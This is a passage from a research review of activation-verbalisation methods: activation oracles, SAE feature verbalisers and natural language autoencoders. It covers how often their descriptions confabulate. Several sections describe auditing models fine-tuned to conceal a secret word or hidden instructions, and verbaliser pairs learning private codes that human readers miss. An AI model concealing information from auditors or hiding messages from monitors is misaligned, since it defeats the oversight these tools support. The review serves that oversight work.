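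$$\max_\phi\ \mathbb{E}_{(h,q,a)}\left[\log P_\phi(a \mid q, h)\right]$$

For example, the control prompt might tell the target model to be formal, and the verbaliser has to answer "Formal and professional" when asked about the assistant's tone.

This assumes that the activations encode the answer. When they don't, the verbaliser can reduce its training loss only by guessing well. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, think this happens often in the LatentQA data, because the control prompts are complicated and the questions are about specific details. They suspect that training on this data teaches verbalisers to be vague and to make things up. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* reports a failed attempt to reproduce LatentQA from the released code and model, and drops it as a baseline.

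Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) consider this dependence on outside answers the main limitation of all such training. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, they instead train the verbaliser by checking whether a second model can rebuild the activation from the description.

### Activation oracles

*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) uses the LatentQA approach with more data and more varied data. The researchers call the trained verbaliser an activation oracle. About 64,000 of their million training examples are questions about system prompts from the LatentQA data. Another 336,000 are yes/no questions adapted from seven existing datasets, on subjects such as sentiment, verb tense and whether a statement is true.

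In the remaining 600,000 examples, the oracle has to predict the words just before or just after the point the activation came from. Any text can supply the answers, so the researchers can generate as many of these examples as they like. The drawback is that more than half of the training teaches the oracle to reconstruct nearby text.

A prompt to the oracle gives the layer number, then one placeholder per activation, then a question, as in "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" The researchers add each activation $v_i$ to the placeholder's vector $h_i$ after the second layer and scale it to the same length:

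$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

The formula sets the strength automatically, so users don't have to search for the right one as Kharlapenko and colleagues did. Karvonen and colleagues added the activation because overwriting the placeholder, as in LatentQA, made the vectors at that position grow about 100,000-fold during training. Training an oracle for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model took 10 hours on one H100 GPU.

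### How far the skill carries

The most interesting tests use models that hold information the oracle could not have read in the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle on the original version of a model, then applied it to copies of that model changed by other training.

In one test, each of 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The researchers demanded the word, recorded the model's activations as it processed the demand, and asked the oracle for the secret. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In a test with hidden instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. Across three secret-keeping tests, the oracle beat every interpretability baseline, and in two it matched or beat the best method that used only the model's text.

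Another test used PersonaQA, in which a model learns invented facts about 100 fictional people. The target model then reads only "My name is" and a name, and the oracle has to state a fact about that person, such as their favourite food. Accuracy was about 14% on the open models, compared with 5% for an untrained verbaliser, and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. These numbers are low, but the facts may be hard to read from the activations by any method. The models answered open questions about the people correctly more than 80% of the time but were close to chance on yes/no versions. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), which introduced PersonaQA, had found no significant improvement over chance with LatentQA.

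Karvonen and colleagues also gave the oracle vectors unlike any in its training. They took a model and a copy of it trained on, for instance, risky financial advice, and gave both a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. They then subtracted the original's activations on this request from the copy's. The oracle described the difference, and an investigator model used the descriptions to infer what the copy had learned. The investigator typically identified the subject, such as finance, but not that the advice was bad. An earlier method designed for such differences did equally well but required tuning for each task.

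More varied training helped. Training on all three kinds of data gave the best results in ten of twelve combinations of model and test. On Qwen3-8B, adding the word-prediction task improved most scores even when the total number of examples stayed the same.

These results are good evidence that oracles can extract something that isn't in the prompt, but they don't show whether the target model or the oracle made the inference. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, a summary of the same research, gives the example of a target model that represents several facts about a user but has not inferred that the user is Irish. An oracle could draw that conclusion itself and report it as the target model's belief. This is the Diana problem again, and training makes it worse in one way, because it rewards the oracle for correct answers however it reaches them.

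The model an oracle is trained from also matters more than the tests suggest. In the secret-keeping experiments, the oracle was trained from a version of the model that had no secrets. *Activation oracles significantly underperform* reports that oracles trained from two models that already had an unusual behaviour rarely identified it. Someone auditing a model may have no version without the behaviour to start from, since some unwanted behaviours emerge during the original training. *When activation oracles learn not to read* reports a related failure, in which an oracle has a blind spot for a concept involved in its own training and is usually confident even when it fails. Disabling some of the oracle's middle and late layers restored the missing answers, so the information had reached the oracle but was lost before it could answer.

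### Training on feature labels

*SAEVerbalizer* trains language models to label sparse autoencoder features. The researchers took passage-based labels from Neuronpedia, a public database, and used a judge model to discard those that were vague or that the passages didn't support. They then trained three sizes of Gemma 3 to produce a feature's label from its direction alone. For features not seen in training, a judge model checked whether the answers agreed with Neuronpedia's labels.

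Agreement rose sharply with model size. With 12,000 training labels and directions from about a quarter of the way through each model, agreement was 20% for the smallest model (1 billion parameters), 33% for the middle one and 48% for the largest (27 billion). Quadrupling the number of labels raised the largest model's score to only 52%. Agreement was much lower for directions from late layers. At layer 53, the largest model reached 25% with 12,000 labels. Part of the reason may be that the researchers insert each direction at the layer it came from and train only the layers above it, so a late insertion leaves few layers to turn the direction into words.

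The skill also carries over to features from separately trained autoencoders and, with an adapter, to features from other models. The adapter is a linear map $A(x)=Wx+b$ that the researchers fit by running both models on the same ordinary text. For a feature direction $v$, only the change in the adapter's output matters:

$$A(h+v)-A(h)=Wv$$

A laboratory could therefore reuse one verbaliser for several models without collecting new labels for each.

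The researchers present the method as an improvement on labels that merely summarise passages, but their score can't show this because those labels are both the training answers and the standard of comparison. A verbaliser with perfect agreement would reproduce every label that is too broad, or that describes what activates a feature but misses what it promotes. The researchers acknowledge that agreement doesn't establish correctness. The score does support the claim that a feature's direction contains enough information to predict its label, which saves searching a large body of text for every new feature.

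### What happened when others used the oracles

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, tried the released Qwen3 oracles on safety-related tasks and found the results mostly disappointing. When they asked the oracles what the target model was doing partway through a maths, physics or logic problem, a judge model rated 49% of the answers vague or generic. Other answers were specific but wrong. For example, when the target model was counting circular arrangements of plates, the oracle described arrangements of the letters in "BANANA".

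Their larger concern was that an oracle may only be rewriting nearby text, which they call text inversion. For instance, an oracle that reports uncertainty about modular arithmetic may only have recovered the words "modular arithmetic" from the text just before the activation.

Jakkli and colleagues designed a test that an oracle can't pass through text inversion. They gave Qwen3 32B pairs of problems, one complete and one with a necessary fact missing, such as the length and width of a swimming pool. They then found 54 neutral phrases that the model wrote in both cases, for instance "That means we only need to". The oracle gave the same classification for both versions in 53 of the 54 cases. It never identified what was missing, and it reported missing information 59% of the time when nothing was missing. The researchers don't report a probe that could find the difference, so the activations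 over such short phrases may not encode it. Either way, the oracle's answers in this test give no information about the target model.

Another test used the oracle to explain backtracking, when a reasoning model stops and changes course. About 10% of the explanations were both correct and specific. That fell to about 5% once the researchers removed cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text. The researchers also planted a different mistake earlier in the reasoning. Whenever the oracle correctly updated its answer, the new answer repeated a keyword from just before the activation.

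The oracle did better on other tests. It chose the right type of reasoning shift from four options in 66% of 15 questions, while a model that saw only the words got 47%. When the researchers weakly steered the target model towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the steering before the text had visibly changed, which is hard to explain by text inversion.

The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, emphasises that the oracle can also answer from facts it learned in training. Qwen3 avoids certain subjects that are censored in China, and the researchers hoped that an oracle would reveal what Qwen3 left out. On some of these subjects, the oracle revealed as much or more when they gave it no activations. The oracle is a copy of Qwen3 with extra training, so it contains the same facts, and the extra training seems to have made it less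 likely to leave them out.

Bauer and colleagues, who include one of these critics and the original oracle paper's lead author, then tried to fix the problems. They replaced the LatentQA data with questions about the target model's own reasoning. To write these questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a chain of reasoning in two and asked something about the second part that the activations from the first part might answer but its text doesn't. This change alone raised the score on their benchmark from 0.24 to 0.31, where 0 is chance. Using activations from five neighbouring layers and making a few other changes raised it to 0.44. The improved oracles are less vague and invent less, but the researchers call the gain in capability marginal and say the oracles still hallucinate frequently.

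They also recommend asking several times. On the secret-word task, a single answer was correct 47% of the time. When they took ten answers and kept only the cases in which at least eight agreed, 94% were correct, though this left only 19% of the cases. Checking for agreement helps catch errors that vary from one sample to the next, but not errors that the oracle makes every time. For example, the oracle that Jakkli and colleagues tested kept offering "10" and "12" when asked to predict the answers to arithmetic problems, including one whose answer was −8369.

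### How the question changes the answer

Some of the low scores reflect how researchers asked the question. Bauer and colleagues noticed that Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" to yes/no questions regardless of the activation. In a test of sycophancy, where the oracle judges whether the target model is deferring to the user's opinion, the original oracle was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. Yet its preference for "No" over "Yes" was usually weaker when the target model was being sycophantic.

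The researchers measured this with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The AUC was 0.83, where chance is 0.5. The activation clearly influenced the oracle, but a user who read only the oracle's answers would have learned nothing.

AUC also varied much less with the phrasing of the question than accuracy did. Bauer and colleagues warn that several of their other measures are sensitive to phrasing too. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two questions for each secret-keeping task and reported results for the better one, which they chose using separate validation prompts. This is fair when the correct answers are available for validation, but an auditor who doesn't know the secret couldn't choose a question this way.

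An oracle that does well on yes/no questions may be a poor choice for open questions, and vice versa. Changing the learning rate used to train the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 sometimes moved its scores on the two formats in opposite directions.

The number of activations given with the question can matter more than any of this. On a backtracking task with Qwen3-8B, the original oracle scored 1.3 out of 5 when it received only the final activation and 2.1 when it received the last 50. The score of 2.1 was higher than Qwen3-8B's own score when it answered the same question from the full text.

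Anyone using an oracle on a new problem should therefore ask each question in several ways, including a version whose correct answer would be "No", and repeat it with activations from unrelated text. If the answer changes with the wording but not with the activations, it comes from the oracle's prior.

### A word the model learns and then explains

A related method starts from a vector whose effect is already known. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), the researchers add a new word to a model's vocabulary and train its vector until requests containing the word produce a chosen kind of answer. They then ask the model what the word means. The vector enters the prompt as an ordinary word would, so they don't need to insert anything at a middle layer.

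One of these words stood for incorrect answers. The researchers had initialised its vector as a copy of the one for "single", which gives no hint of the meaning. They asked the model a set of questions, such as what kinds of responses the word describes and what a plan for such an answer would look like. A second model, Gemini, summarised the replies, and the summary conveyed that the word made the model answer incorrectly. Not every question produced a useful reply for every word, so the summary reflects the replies taken together and is little evidence of how reliable any one of them is.

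The researchers check a description with a plug-in test, in which they replace the new word with the description and see whether the model behaves the same way. If the word makes the model answer incorrectly, an instruction built from the description should too. A fluent description that is too vague to act on will fail, even if a reader would find it convincing.

A description that passes the test is enough to cause the behaviour, but other descriptions might be too, and the model need not represent the word in those terms. The test also requires knowing what the word does. The effect of an activation taken from the middle of a conversation isn't known in advance, so there is nothing to compare the behaviour with until someone intervenes on the target model.

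## Can a description be tested by rebuilding the activation from it?

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is trained to rebuild activations from descriptions of them, so it doesn't need the outside answers that activation oracles train on. A verbaliser turns an activation into text, and a second model, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. If the rebuilt vector is close to the original, the text must have carried information about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic and released trained pairs for four open models. Chalnev (2026) independently developed a very similar design in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, but judged that the outputs, though often plausible, lost a great deal of information and were usually guesses about the surrounding text.

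### How the pair learns

Both models start as copies of the target model. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt in which the activation takes the place of one token's embedding, and it writes a few short passages. The reconstructor consists of the target's layers only up to layer $\ell$, the one the activation came from. It reads the description, and a learned affine map converts its final vector into an estimate of the activation. Training minimises the squared error of that estimate:

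$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim AV(\cdot\mid h)}\left[\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $z$ the description, $AV$ the verbaliser and $AR$ the reconstructor. The researchers first rescale every activation to length 1, so only its direction matters.

They report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this error with the error from always guessing the mean activation $\bar h$:

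$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert_2^2}$$

An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the mean, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect. If guessing the mean gave an error of 0.5 and the trained pair gave an error of 0.15, the FVE would be 0.7.

An untrained copy writes nonsense when it receives a middle-layer activation in place of a word, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin with supervised training. Claude Opus 4.5 writes summaries of many text snippets. The verbaliser learns to produce each summary from the activation at the end of its snippet, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3–0.4.

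The next stage is reinforcement learning, which needs no more summaries. For the open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation and receives a higher reward for those that lead to a better reconstruction. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions by ordinary regression. A penalty keeps the verbaliser from moving too far from the way it wrote after supervised training. The FVE rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, and the pairs in the paper reached 0.6–0.8. On Gemma 3 27B, raising it from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs.

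The descriptions also become more informative to a reader as FVE rises. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* shows this with pairs of similar texts that have opposite answers to a question, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". A judge model sees only a description and has to say who lent the book. The researchers compare the probability it gives the correct answer when it sees the matching description and when it sees the other text's description. After supervised training, the matching description typically made the correct answer about two to three times as probable. A few hundred updates of reinforcement learning raised this to between three and eleven times.

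### What a good reconstruction leaves open

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that rebuilding an activation from its description tests only whether the description is enough to identify the activation. A description can pass that test and still be wrong about what the activation does.

A description could allow accurate reconstruction without being a reliable explanation. The verbaliser and reconstructor train together, so they could develop a private code in which an odd choice of words carries information that a human reader would miss. The verbaliser could also rely on text inversion, recovering the input text from the activation, as critics suspected activation oracles of doing. And false claims could remain because training gives almost no reward for removing them.

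Some false claims may even improve the reconstruction. When the target model processed a text about Korean historical records, the verbaliser's description included a false claim that the text mentioned *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the annals of the Joseon dynasty. The title still points the reconstructor towards Korean history, the right region of activation space. A vaguer but entirely true description might have scored worse.

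### Tests for private codes

If the pair relied on exact wording, rewriting the description would damage the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a similar result on one of the released pairs. Having an unrelated model rewrite the description changed the score by only 2.1% as much as substituting a description of a different activation.

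Two other rewrites did lower the FVE substantially. One compressed the description to two or three sentences, and the other removed contradictory claims. The researchers point out that both remove information, so the drop in FVE isn't clear evidence of a code. Still, when two claims contradict each other, at least one is false, so the drop after the second rewrite probably means the reconstructor was using some false text.

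These tests can also miss a code that depends on a description's meaning rather than its wording. Suppose the pair has learned to use "the mirror is red" whenever the activation encodes something unrelated. Paraphrasing the sentence or translating it into French would not expose this convention, because the new version would still describe a red mirror.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) found codes of this sort in small artificial settings. The texts were stories and marketplace scenes made from templates, so the correct content of every activation was known. In all five runs of standard training, the reconstruction came to depend on false statements. To check that these were private conventions, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had never trained on the verbaliser's outputs. The share of coded statements that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to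 8–23%. True statements kept their influence, which they should also have lost if the new reconstructor were merely weaker.

So far, this evidence is about toy models. The paraphrase results make it unlikely that the released pairs and the Claude versions use a code in the phrasing, but they can't rule out a code made of false statements. Starting with supervised training probably helps prevent codes, since in some early runs without it, the text degenerated into gibberish while the FVE kept rising.

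### Copied text

A description has fewer than 500 tokens, and the training contexts are longer than that, so the verbaliser can't copy out the whole input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that descriptions sometimes quote sentences from the context word for word, though most of a description's text is not quotation.

The verbaliser may not need to copy much. The open-model descriptions usually have three paragraphs, and the last one names the final token and the phrase around it. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, cite earlier work in which deleting this paragraph ruined the reconstruction, while deleting the other two made hardly any difference. They also trained a pair on Qwen2.5-7B, starting from descriptions that contained only the last paragraph. It reached an FVE of 0.67, compared with 0.70 for the full version. On this model, a high FVE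 could come mostly from correctly naming the last few words of the input, which anyone can read directly.

The best evidence that NLAs can describe more than the input comes from models that hide something. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used models that conceal a secret word, like those in the oracle tests. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of the altered model and had an NLA describe the difference. For most of the altered models, the description revealed the word. Further reinforcement learning on such differences improved the results, including on models held out from that training. They also report that, across four target models from three families, NLAs mostly work on finetuned versions of the model they were trained for. However, their test only checks for a single word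 that the researchers already know, so it gives little indication of how far to trust the rest of a description.

### How many claims are true

To measure confabulation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 verbaliser on text like that used for pretraining. Claude Haiku 4.5 then extracted the claims that could be checked against the text and judged each one. Claims about the theme of the text were true more often than claims about specifics. Zhang and Turner put the share of true claims at 64% for themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for details such as quotations. Most false claims were related to the subject of the text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives a typical example in which Claude was completing a couplet about a rabbit and the description included the false claim that the context contained the phrase "Wearing my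 white jacket".

The researchers then tested whether the reconstructor could detect such invented claims. They deleted one claim at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more than deleting false ones. Among false claims, deleting those related to the context worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. The pattern holds on average but is noisy on individual texts, and the researchers call the reconstructor "only a weak per-claim verifier".

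The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat through training on the Claude models, even though true claims help more than false ones in rebuilding the activation. The quality of the writing declined over the same training.

Dingeto's audit of the released Qwen2.5-7B pair suggests why. It replaces each claim $c$ with a false alternative and leaves the rest of the description $z$ alone, then measures the drop in a reconstruction score $\tilde r$, which is 0 at chance and 1 for a perfect match:

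$$\Delta\tilde r(c) = \tilde r(z) - \tilde r(z_{\neg c})$$

The full descriptions scored 0.84. Of 1,517 specific claims, only about 2% lowered the score by more than 0.05 when Dingeto falsified them. This is a lower bound, because the test isn't very sensitive. In a control, a similar method detected a topic that the activation was known to encode only 28% of the time. If the main test misses as much, the true share would still be only 7% or 8%. The score held up under paraphrase but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, so it seems to depend on the gist of the description.

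This may be partly because the activation holds few of these specifics. A probe recovered specific facts about a third as well as it recovered the gist. The activation must still hold some of them, because the target model's next-token predictions reflect them. But if a detail is hard to find in the activation and the reconstructor makes no use of it, the verbaliser can make it up without making the reconstruction worse.

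Denamganaï gets a similar result by treating the task as a choice between rival descriptions. The reconstructor is trained to produce one activation from one description, so training never requires a description to rule anything out. Denamganaï tested the consequences by using the reconstructor to rank competing descriptions against the real activation. The correct description ranked above descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. It ranked above a fluent rival that differed in a single false claim only 60.2% of the time over 35 cases. The standard error was 6.7 points, so this is only about one and a half standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing.

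This experiment could make the method look worse than it is, because the "right" account is the verbaliser's own description, which may already contain false claims. In some pairs, the edit may have replaced one false claim with another, which would give no reason to expect the original to score better. Even so, the contrast with 320 out of 320 is large, and it fits the results for Alice and Bob. A reader can learn something specific from the description as a whole, but can't use the reconstruction score to decide which of its sentences to believe.

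The reconstructor also doesn't seem to work as a general checker of descriptions from other sources. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, a blog post on the interpretability platform Neuronpedia, Lin and Chanin (2026) used it to score ordinary labels for sparse autoencoder features, and the scores were almost always very bad. This is weak evidence because they suspect a flaw in their approach, perhaps because a feature's direction differs from the model's usual activations.

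### Replications on open models

The finding that the false-claim rate stays flat has not held up well outside the Claude models. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* examined the four released pairs and also retrained NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma 3 12B and Apertus 8B. In the released pairs, between 76% and 93% of claims were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. In the retrained ones, the figure was 78–84%, after rising by at most 11 percentage points during reinforcement learning. The FVE had correlations of 0.78 to 0.96 with an index of confabulation, but half of this index counts writing defects, so the correlations overstate what is known about false claims alone.

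Zhang and Turner found a sharper decline on Qwen2.5-7B. The share of claims that were true of the text fell from 21% after supervised training to 7.6% by the end of training, even though they asked the judge to be lenient with partial credit.

Several differences could explain the disagreement with Anthropic. The open models are probably much smaller than Opus 4.6, and the judges and their instructions differ. "Unsupported" is also a broader category than "false". The judge in the first of these studies sees only the text before the activation, so it could mark a correct claim about what the target model expects next as unsupported. The claims would still be unreliable, because most claims about entities and details were false in the Opus 4.6 sample too.

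FVE is a poor guide to which of two pairs makes more accurate claims. The Opus 4.6 pair had an FVE of 0.61, lower than the 0.70 that Zhang and Turner reached on Qwen, yet its claims were true far more often.

A different reward may reduce the problem. With unit-length activations, the best possible error for a description $z$ depends only on the average $\mu(z)$ of all the activations that would receive that description:

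$$\min_{\lVert u\rVert=1}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert h-u\rVert_2^2 \mid z\right] = 2 - 2\lVert\mu(z)\rVert_2$$

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A description that correctly narrows this to "left or right" is informative, but it gets no credit because the average of left and right is zero, the same as the average of all four directions.

To reward such partial information, *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* proposes Flow-NLA, in which the reconstructor receives the description along with a noisy copy of the activation and has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between "right" and "up", a description that rules out "up" makes the noise easier to remove and so earns a reward. The share of unsupported claims fell from 84% with the standard method to 72% with Flow-NLA on Qwen, from 78% to 61% on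 Gemma, and from 81% to 73% on Apertus, while the descriptions remained about as useful for answering questions. Most claims are still unsupported, however, and the new reward, like the standard one, doesn't check them against the text.

### The prior in the starting descriptions

Reinforcement learning starts from what the verbaliser learned in the supervised stage, when it trained on material that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from text alone, without seeing any activations. The prompt asked Opus to list the most important features a language model would use to predict what comes next, focusing on what that model "must be 'thinking about'" where the text ends. It suggested features such as narrative momentum, genre signals and hedging language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this prompt "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases.

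They did this to prepare the verbaliser for its eventual task. They tried to limit the damage by using mostly ordinary text instead of chat transcripts, because ordinary text has no assistant whose motives Opus might speculate about. They did not study the effect carefully. The style of the summaries, short paragraphs with bold topic headings, persists to the end of training. The penalty that keeps the descriptions readable also keeps them close to this starting point. So when a verbaliser writes that the model expects a certain kind of continuation, it is using a form of sentence it learned from another model's guesses.

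Zhang and Turner changed the starting descriptions Claude wrote to test how much of their content persists. First they added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every description. After supervised training, the verbaliser added it to every answer. Reinforcement learning eliminated it within the first 100 of about 780 iterations. Then they had Claude work a love of Carthage into the descriptions, mostly as metaphors. After 200 iterations, only 0.6% of answers still mentioned the city. Descriptions have a length limit, so words that don't help the reconstructor take up space that other words could use.

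In the third experiment, which is less reassuring, Zhang and Turner told Claude to make every statement false but related to the text. The pair that started from these descriptions ended with an FVE of 0.68, almost the same as the ordinary pair's 0.70, but only 0.7% of its claims were true of the text, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary pair. Reinforcement learning had raised that share from 0.08% to 0.7%, so it pushed slightly towards truth, but not nearly enough to undo the effect of starting from false descriptions.

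Claude didn't follow the instruction perfectly. It almost always quoted the snippet's final word correctly, which alone may account for much of the FVE. The experiment also used only one small model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's configuration. The experiment still shows that two verbalisers can reconstruct activations about equally well while differing tenfold in how often their claims are true, a difference that came from what Claude wrote at the start.

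### Reading for themes and for repetition

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend that readers of these descriptions look for themes rather than rely on specific details, and give more weight to a claim that appears at several token positions.

The first rule has good support as a comparison, since 64% is well above 24%. It is a weaker reason to believe any particular theme, because about a third of the theme claims were false even on Opus 4.6. A text's theme is also what is easiest to learn by reading it, so the most reliable claims tend to add the least to what a reader could get from the text. The researchers also found some support inside the model, where the descriptions agreed strongly with the active sparse autoencoder features, although the descriptions were often more specific.

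All the rates above concern claims about the input, which researchers can check against the text. They can't check a claim such as "the model suspects a trick" this way. Anthropic warns that the same kind of error could extend to claims about the model's reasoning, and advises corroborating them by independent methods. These tests don't show whether claims about reasoning are more or less accurate than claims about the input.

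For the second rule, the researchers described the activations at the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often a claim about the final token's activation also appeared at the earlier positions. Recurring claims were more likely to be true. This supports using repetition to sort claims, but the repetitions are not independent confirmations, because neighbouring activations share nearly all of their context. Suppose a verbaliser produces a particular false detail at 20% of positions. If its errors were independent, that detail would appear at three given positions 0.8% of the time, but if a single misleading cue in the text causes the error at all three, the figure stays close to 20%.

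Training can also make descriptions repeat the same claim. After the supervised stage of the first Carthage experiment, every description ended with the same irrelevant sentence, so a reader who trusted repetition would have believed it. Reinforcement learning removed that sentence because it was the same for every activation and gave the reconstructor no information. But an error that changes with the text's topic does give the reconstructor information, so training may well preserve it.

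## Does the answer come from the activation or from the model's prior?

A correct claim in a description can come from three places. Suppose a target model reads a message from someone called Mohammad Aziz, and a verbaliser given one of the target's activations writes that the speaker is from Pakistan. The claim could come from the input text, if the message mentioned a childhood in Lahore and the activation encodes those words. It could come from the target model's own knowledge, if the target has learned where this man is from and the activation encodes that. Or the verbaliser might recover only the name from the activation and add a likely country from its own knowledge.

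Only the target model's knowledge counts as privileged information, but the verbaliser's sentence reads the same wherever its content came from. Using a copy of the target as the verbaliser doesn't solve the problem, because a copy can still add facts from memory, as it may have done with Diana's dates.

### Benchmarks that the text alone can answer

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tried to separate these sources in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They began with six sets of factual questions that earlier researchers had used to evaluate verbalisers. In one set, the target model reads a text fragment about paella, and the verbaliser has to name the country the dish comes from. The other sets cover currencies, athletes' sports and positions, the makers of products, and constellations.

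The researchers tested two methods on Llama 3.1 8B, using copies of the same model as target and verbaliser. Patchscopes inserts a single activation into a copy with no further training. In the second method, a verbaliser trained on the LatentQA data receives the activations of every token. For comparison, the researchers gave an ordinary copy of the model the original text and the question, but no activations.

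The text-only model and the LatentQA verbaliser both averaged 0.64 over the six sets, while Patchscopes averaged 0.38. On Ministral 8B, a Mistral model, the text-only model did best, with 0.68 against 0.61 for LatentQA and 0.27 for Patchscopes.

The verbalisers must still have used the activations, because they never received the text and had no other way to learn that it was about paella. But these questions can't show whether they learned anything more. Li and colleagues point out that such a test can show that the target's processing has removed information about the input, but not that it has added any.

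Results on some tasks also differ from the averages. With Llama, the LatentQA verbaliser beat the text-only model on athletes' positions (0.66 to 0.59) and sports (0.84 to 0.76), and both differences were statistically significant. Privileged information could explain this, but the scoring favours the verbaliser. An answer counted only if it appeared in the first 20 tokens. LatentQA training teaches a model to answer briefly, while an ordinary chat model often starts with a preamble.

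The Patchscopes scores can change with how the evaluation is run. When the researchers ran the same evaluation in sequence instead of in parallel on separate GPUs, the Llama average rose from 0.38 to 0.49. A difference of a few hundredths between Patchscopes and another method is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

### Answering from reconstructed text

A verbaliser could match the text-only model by recovering the text from the activations and then answering from that text. To test whether this is possible, Li and colleagues trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from the target's layer-15 activations. They then gave the reconstruction and the question to an ordinary model that received no activations.

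The reconstruction was almost perfect when it used the activations of every token, but when it used only the last token's activation, it kept the structure of the text and lost many details. For example, "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

Answers from the full reconstructions were about as accurate as the LatentQA verbaliser's, matching or beating them on four of the six question sets and doing worse on the two about athletes. Answers from single-activation reconstructions matched or beat Patchscopes on three sets and did worse on the others. Patchscopes again benefited from lenient scoring, which counted a question as correct if any of 32 insertion layers produced the answer. With a single insertion layer, its scores fell to between 0.06 and 0.16.

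The experiment shows that text inversion is enough to explain the benchmark scores, but not that verbalisers work this way, since a model could use the same activations without reconstructing the words.

### Invented people

To test whether a verbaliser can convey information that only the target has, the researchers needed facts that were missing from both the text and the verbaliser's training. They created PersonaQA, a set of 72 fictional people, each with a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, board game and kind of music. They trained target models on about 36,000 short biographies and interviews of these people. They then gave the target only "My name is" and a name, as in the tests of activation oracles.

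The dataset has three versions. In the original, the facts fit the name, so Mohammad Aziz is from Pakistan and likes cricket. In the shuffled version, the researchers redistributed the facts, so Aziz is from France and likes skiing. In the fictional version, both the names and the facts are made up. For example, Gravos Brixuna is from Veloria and plays zephyrball.

The results for the question about country were:

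| Version of the facts | Text-only model | Patchscopes | LatentQA verbaliser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| Shuffled | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Fictional | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the first row, the LatentQA verbaliser did twice as well as the text-only model, but its score fell almost to zero when the name no longer suggested the answer. The first row alone therefore does not show that the verbaliser read the target's knowledge. On the fictional version, both verbalisers scored zero on all six attributes, although the target could complete sentences about these people correctly between 50% and 92% of the time, depending on the attribute.

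Li and colleagues also scored the answers about the shuffled targets against the original facts. The LatentQA verbaliser gave the country that fits the name 94% of the time, even though the target had learned a different country. They conclude that the verbaliser was answering from its own knowledge.

Another possible explanation is that the activation still encodes an older association, which the verbaliser read correctly. The target is also a Llama model, and it presumably associated the name with Pakistan before the researchers taught it about France. In both cases, a user would be wrong to take the description as evidence of what the target had learned about this person.

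A further experiment varied the target and the verbaliser separately. The researchers inserted the target's activation for a person's name into a prompt that asked the verbaliser to describe the person, then checked the description against the shuffled facts. When the verbaliser was an ordinary Llama model, accuracy was 1% to 3%, whether or not the target had learned those facts. When both models had learned them, accuracy was 19% to 35%, depending on the layer. So the target's knowledge made no visible difference unless the verbaliser had it too.

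### How far the argument goes

Li and colleagues suggest that a verbaliser may need to be trained on the same data as its target. To test this, they built a larger dataset of 200 fictional people, with at most ten possible answers per attribute. They taught the target about all 200 and the verbaliser about 160, then asked about the other 40. The LatentQA verbaliser now averaged 0.24 over the six attributes, and Patchscopes averaged 0.35.

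They also tested the reverse case, in which the verbaliser had learned facts about the fictional people and the target was an ordinary Llama model that had not. A faithful verbaliser should score zero because the target doesn't contain those facts, but the LatentQA verbaliser averaged 0.27 and Patchscopes 0.37. The researchers conclude that the verbaliser supplies its own knowledge when the target has none.

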